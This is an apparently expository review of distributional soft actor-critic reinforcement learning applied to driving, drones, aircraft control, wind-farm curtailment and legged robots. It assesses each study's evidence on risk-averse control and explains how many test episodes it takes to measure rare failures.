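Duan, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Encoding Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Autonomous Driving in Multi-lane Scenarios*, trained a version of Gaussian DSAC to drive on a one-way, four-lane highway. They built the road in the traffic simulator SUMO from a 32-kilometre stretch of China's Lianhuo Highway. The number of nearby vehicles changes constantly, but the neural network's input must have a fixed size. Their algorithm, E-DSAC, therefore runs each vehicle's details, such as distance and relative speed, through a small network and adds up the results. The sum has the same length for any number of vehicles and doesn't depend on the order in which the sensors list them.

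The baseline was ordinary Gaussian DSAC, which received data on the six nearest vehicles, sorted by distance. Over five training runs with the same six vehicles, E-DSAC averaged a return of 14,398, compared with 4,556 for the baseline. Both have a distributional critic, so the gain comes from the encoding. The team also added the encoding to SAC, TD3 and DDPG and found it compatible with all three.

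The agent maximises its average return, with a penalty of 5,000 for a collision, for leaving the road or for changing lanes again within three seconds. It can therefore accept some risk of the penalty in order to drive faster. If episodes run for the full 500 steps, E-DSAC earns about 29 per step, so with γ = 0.99 its discounted future return is about 2,900. An overtaking manoeuvre that adds 100 to the discounted return if it succeeds then raises the average return as long as the crash probability is below about 1.25%.

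In 100 simulated drives covering about 300 kilometres, E-DSAC averaged 113 km/h, compared with 100 km/h for the DSAC baseline and 102 km/h for SUMO's rule-based driver. As evidence of safety, Duan and colleagues plot the distances to the cars ahead and behind and judge them reasonable, but they don't report the number of collisions. They describe the slower baseline as conservative, but its low return suggests that it was slow because it hadn't learned to overtake, rather than because it was avoiding risk.

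The team then tested the policy in a Chang-an SUV on a 170-metre road in Suzhou. The policy controlled only the steering, while a separate system held the speed at 20 km/h and software simulated all the other traffic. The car changed lanes smoothly around slow and stationary virtual cars. When a person turned the steering wheel by hand, once to about 50 degrees, the policy brought the car back to its lane. The policy therefore coped with real steering, which lagged its commands by about 0.1 seconds, but the paper's seven drives total only about 1.2 kilometres.

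Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent that Wurman and colleagues presented in 2022, learned to drive in a video game with a quantile version of SAC. *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) cites it as an example of DSAC, with some adaptations, handling a complex control problem, but does not include it in its lists of methods that use the distribution to control risk. Sophy is evidence that distributional critics can support high performance, but a racing game gives little reason to avoid risks that would be unacceptable on a road.

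### Drones in simulated rooms

*Parallel Distributional Prioritized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Kolling, Kich and colleagues, 2023) compares SAC with PDSAC, a distributional version whose critic has fixed bins. Each agent learned to fly a drone to a target in Gazebo, a robot simulator, using 23 laser distance readings. After training, each agent made 100 test flights, 25 to each of four fixed targets.

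In an empty room, PDSAC reached the target every time and SAC half the time. In a room with four pillars, PDSAC succeeded in 81% of flights, and in all of them when it replayed the transitions with the largest errors more often. In a third room, with obstacles at different heights, all the agents did worse and none was clearly better than the rest.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic, because PDSAC also collected data with four exploring drones at once. The 100 flights may also amount to only about four different tests. In the empty room, SAC had exactly the same success rate, average reward and standard deviation with and without the modified replay, which would happen if each version reached two of the four targets on all 25 flights and always missed the other two.

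A success rate also doesn't distinguish collisions from flights that ran out of time. The reward was 200 for arriving and −20 for a collision. If staying put earned nothing, an agent that maximised its average reward would set off even when it expected to crash nine times out of ten. None of the agents used a risk measure that could have changed that preference.

### Flight near the point of stall

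In *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023) tested quantile DSAC at Delft University of Technology on a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation II research aircraft. The agent adjusts the elevator, ailerons and rudder 100 times a second to follow target pitch and roll angles and keep the aircraft from slipping sideways. They trained ten SAC agents, ten risk-neutral DSAC agents and ten risk-averse ones. The risk-averse agents maximised the Wang measure with β = 0.5, a mild setting that gives the worst 5% of outcomes about 13% of the weight.

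| | SAC | Risk-neutral DSAC | Risk-averse DSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | −149 | −122 | −118 |
| Standard deviation of return | 177 | 32 | 31 |
| Tracking error | 12.5 | 12.4 | 12.0 |

The clearest result is the 82% drop in the standard deviation (p = 0.000005). The improvement in average return could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Because the risk-neutral agents' returns are just as steady, the drop in standard deviation must come from the distributional critic or from something that accompanied it, such as the layer normalisation that Seres and colleagues describe only for the quantile critics. Risk aversion did not measurably worsen performance in these ordinary manoeuvres. The risk-averse agents even had a statistically significant 4% lower tracking error than SAC.

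To test caution, the team commanded a sustained climb. After 60 seconds the target pitch was 45 degrees, which the aircraft can't reach without stalling, when the wings lose lift. The risk-neutral agent pulled the elevator further, and the aircraft began to oscillate and lose altitude. The risk-averse agent held the angle of attack at 10 degrees and kept climbing steadily. It earned less reward at the end because it had stopped following the target.

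This comparison isolates the effect of risk aversion, since both agents have the same kind of critic. The result is also what a designer would want, because the reward penalises only tracking error, not stalling. But the comparison covers only one manoeuvre, and Seres and colleagues don't report how many of the ten agents of each type would have stalled.

The reason the agent avoided the stall is also uncertain. Seres and colleagues chose near-stall flight partly because the agents had explored it so little. They argue that safety doesn't depend on whether the critic's spread reflects randomness or ignorance, because a cautious agent should avoid both. But a quantile critic doesn't reliably predict a wide spread in unfamiliar states, so the agent may have avoided the stall only because of how its network happened to extrapolate. Training episodes lasted 30 seconds, and the 45-degree command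 came 60 seconds into the flight.

### A wind farm that can move the price

In *Every minute counts*, Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026) used quantile DSAC to decide when a 370-megawatt offshore wind farm should reduce its output. The farm sells electricity a day ahead, based on a forecast. For every 15-minute period, it then receives or pays an imbalance price for the difference between what it promised and delivered. When the Belgian grid has too much electricity, this price can become negative, so a farm earns money by delivering less than it promised.

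The farm is large enough to affect the price. If it cuts its output too much, it can turn the grid's surplus into a shortage and make the price positive. It then has to pay for the electricity it failed to deliver. Bruninx and colleagues call this an overshoot. Nobody knows the final price until the period ends, so the agent has to act on estimates that the grid operator publishes every minute.

The simulator combined real grid data from 2022 and 2023 with measurements from the Norther wind farm. The agents trained on the first 18 months, with five runs per algorithm, and were tested on the last six. The table gives the average imbalance cost per megawatt of capacity for each 15-minute period, where a negative cost is income.

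| Controller | Average cost (€) |
|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 |
| Fixed price thresholds, common in industry | 1.47 |
| SAC | −0.02 |
| Risk-neutral DSAC | −0.12 |

DSAC's advantage over SAC is small but consistent, since its worst training run beat SAC's best. For a farm of this size, a difference of €0.10 amounts to about €1.3 million a year. How often the agent acts has a far larger effect, and DSAC's cost rose to €1.78 when it made a decision every 15 minutes instead of every minute.

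To make the agents risk-averse, Bruninx and colleagues trained the risk-neutral ones for another 50,000 episodes with CVaR(0.05) or CVaR(0.01) as the objective. Overshoots fell by 16% with CVaR(0.05) and by 27% with CVaR(0.01), because the agents spent less time reducing output. Average income fell by €0.03 to €0.05, which is within the variation between runs. The risk-averse agents were trained to reduce costs in the worst periods, but their average cost in the worst 1% of periods did not differ significantly from the risk-neutral agents' €54.82.

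Much of that tail is outside the agent's control. The largest losses include periods when the wind is weaker than forecast and the price is positive. The farm then owes electricity it can't produce, and reducing output would only add to the shortfall. Bruninx and colleagues separated these periods from the rest and found that tail losses were slightly smaller in the situations where unnecessary cuts in output had caused them. An agent's caution can only affect the risks its own actions create, so a real improvement may not show up in total losses.

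The size of the drop in overshoots is less certain than the averages suggest. Runs whose risk-neutral agent overshot most improved by up to 50%, while the others hardly changed. Bruninx and colleagues attribute this to the different starting points. Some of the improvement could also be regression towards the mean, since unusually bad results tend to improve on their own. Training the risk-neutral agents for the same extra 50,000 episodes would have shown how much of the improvement came from changing the objective.

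### Walking robots

Risk-averse training has gone furthest towards real hardware in walking robots, but mostly with distributional versions of PPO, which suits fast simulators. Schneider and colleagues used a quantile critic to train a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The policy takes its level of caution as an input, much as it does in risk-conditioned DSAC.

They first compared algorithms with a risk-neutral objective, using ten training runs each. Their distributional PPO averaged a return of 27.6, ordinary PPO 27.9 and quantile DSAC 21.1. DSAC failed to learn to walk properly. The PPO settings came from earlier work that had tuned them extensively for this task, which may have put DSAC at a disadvantage. Even so, adding a distributional critic did not raise PPO's average return, and DSAC's good results on the standard MuJoCo robots did not carry over to this one.

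On a simulated obstacle course, the robot walked faster and attempted every obstacle with a risk-seeking setting, but it fell on most of its attempts at a staircase with 25-centimetre steps. With a risk-averse setting, it descended the stairs safely every time but would not climb a 55-centimetre barrier or step into an 85-centimetre pit, even when the operator commanded it to. Caution therefore makes the robot slower and less responsive to commands, and the operator has to decide when that is acceptable. On the real ANYmal, the cautious policy likewise stayed in front of a large step, while the risk-seeking one climbed it.

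Schneider and colleagues don't say how many attempts the robot made on the course. In a larger simulation, with 72 robots on each piece of terrain, they measured how often episodes ended early and how closely the robots followed the commanded speed. They found that both measures supported what they had seen on the course. But they trained only one policy per method for this test, so differences between methods may be due to chance.

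Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, trained an Aliengo robot on CVaR(0.5). They report that the real robot crossed difficult ground, carried shifting loads and recovered from strong pushes without cameras or laser sensors. To teach the robot about danger, they gave it a one in 10,000 chance of losing between 20 and 150 points whenever it exceeded a limit in simulation, such as a roll of one radian. They intended these penalties to barely change the average return but greatly affect the worst outcomes.

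The penalties are probably too rare to have that effect. Even a robot that exceeded all five limits at once would lose only 0.047 points per step on average. CVaR(0.5) at most doubles this to 0.094, while walking at the commanded speed earns up to 5. If caution made the robot sturdier, it more likely did so by making the robot less exposed to common variation in training, such as random changes in the simulated physics.

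Shi and colleagues expect the cautious policy to do worse in ordinary conditions, so they suggest switching between it and a neutral policy. The switch depends on the interquartile range, the gap between the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles of the return. They prefer it to the variance because outliers affect it less. This is a weakness for safety, because a rare disaster is an outlier. Action B from the earlier examples, with its 5% chance of −28, has an interquartile range of zero, so the robot would use its neutral policy even though a rare fall was possible.

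*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) adapts walking policies trained with a CVaR constraint, using a bandit algorithm, a method that learns the best option from results. It tests this approach in eight simulated settings not used in training and on a real Unitree Go2 robot.

### From simulation to hardware

Distributional critics work on real machines. Schneider and colleagues list robots that grasp objects, robots that play soccer and balloons that navigate the stratosphere. Shi and colleagues point out that the soccer robot's critic, which resembles C51, was not used to manage risk. Success on hardware is therefore little evidence about caution unless the test compares a cautious policy with a risk-neutral one, as the ANYmal step test did.

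A simulator can also make caution look better or worse than it is. The wind-farm simulator replays real grid data and recalculates the price after each decision, so its main error is likely in how other market participants would react. The Cessna model has perfect sensors. The highway simulator adds noise to the sensors but controls the other drivers with fixed rules, so the critic's distribution can't include collisions caused by drivers who break those rules.

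*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives a condition under which caution makes up for such errors. At deployment, its policy evaluates a cost critic only at quantile fractions between a chosen level η and 1, where the costs are highest. This should lower the expected cost compared with a risk-neutral policy. If the reduction is at least as large as the extra cost that the gap between simulation and reality could cause, the real system also stays within its cost limit. For example, if the gap could add up to 5 units of cost per episode, the cautious policy has to lower the expected cost by at least 5. The largest possible extra cost is hard to estimate because the bound depends on how much real data the designer has.

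When the level of caution is chosen at deployment, the robot has to judge the danger from its sensor readings. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) notes that this works less well when the readings give incomplete evidence of a hidden hazard. In a simulated marine task, making the risk preference robust led to more successful trips and fewer collisions at all three difficulty levels.

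### How many episodes does it take to measure rare failures?

Suppose a controller fails in a share p of its episodes. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent episodes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest plausible failure rate after n episodes with no failures, which is roughly 3/n. After 100 episodes without a failure, the true rate could still be 3%. Comparing two controllers takes many more episodes, because both rates are uncertain. The table uses 95% confidence for a single controller. For a comparison, it uses an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

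| Claim | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Fails in less than 1% of episodes | 299, with no failures |
| Fails in less than 0.1% of episodes | 2,995, with no failures |
| Caution halves the failure rate from 2% to 1% | about 2,300 per controller |
| Caution halves the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.1% | about 23,500 per controller |

By this standard, most of the tests above are far too short. Even if E-DSAC had not crashed in its 300 simulated kilometres, its true rate could still have been one crash per 100 kilometres. Seven successful drives in a real car rule out only failure rates above about 35%. The one near-stall manoeuvre in the Delft study shows that risk aversion can change how an agent flies, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

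The wind-farm study is the exception. Its six months of data contain about 17,700 settlement periods, so the worst 1% consists of about 177. The effective number is smaller because neighbouring periods share the same weather, but it is still large enough to take seriously the finding that the overall tail did not improve.

Repeating episodes with one trained policy doesn't show how much policies vary between training runs. If one run in ten produced a dangerous policy, a study with five runs would miss it 59% of the time, and it would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of finding one. In a fast simulator, additional training runs take much more compute than additional episodes. On hardware, both take a lot of time, and every failure can damage the machine. Testing hard conditions more often, then correcting for how often they actually occur, can reduce the number of episodes needed, but only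 for dangers the designers already know about.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Agents compared | Setting | Safety result | Cost of caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, highway driving | E-DSAC, Gaussian DSAC, rule-based driver | SUMO, 5 runs; short drives in a real car | Distances to other cars, no collision count | No risk-averse agent |
| Kolling and colleagues, drone navigation | PDSAC, SAC | Gazebo, 100 test flights | Reached the target in 100% and 50% of flights in an empty room | No risk-averse agent |
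| Seres and colleagues, flight control | SAC, risk-neutral and risk-averse DSAC | Simulated Cessna, 10 runs each | Risk-averse agent avoided a stall in one manoeuvre | Lower reward near stall, none measured elsewhere |
| Bruninx and colleagues, wind farm | SAC, risk-neutral and risk-averse DSAC | Simulator with real grid data, 5 runs each | Overshoots down 16% to 27%, worst 1% unchanged | €0.03 to €0.05 per megawatt per period, within the noise |
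| Schneider and colleagues, walking | Distributional PPO, PPO, DSAC | Simulation, 1 run per method for risk; real ANYmal | Cautious robot descended stairs safely on every attempt | Slower, and would not climb large obstacles |
| Shi and colleagues, walking | Distributional policy gradient with CVaR(0.5) | Simulation; real Aliengo | Withstood pushes and shifting loads | Worse performance expected in ordinary conditions |
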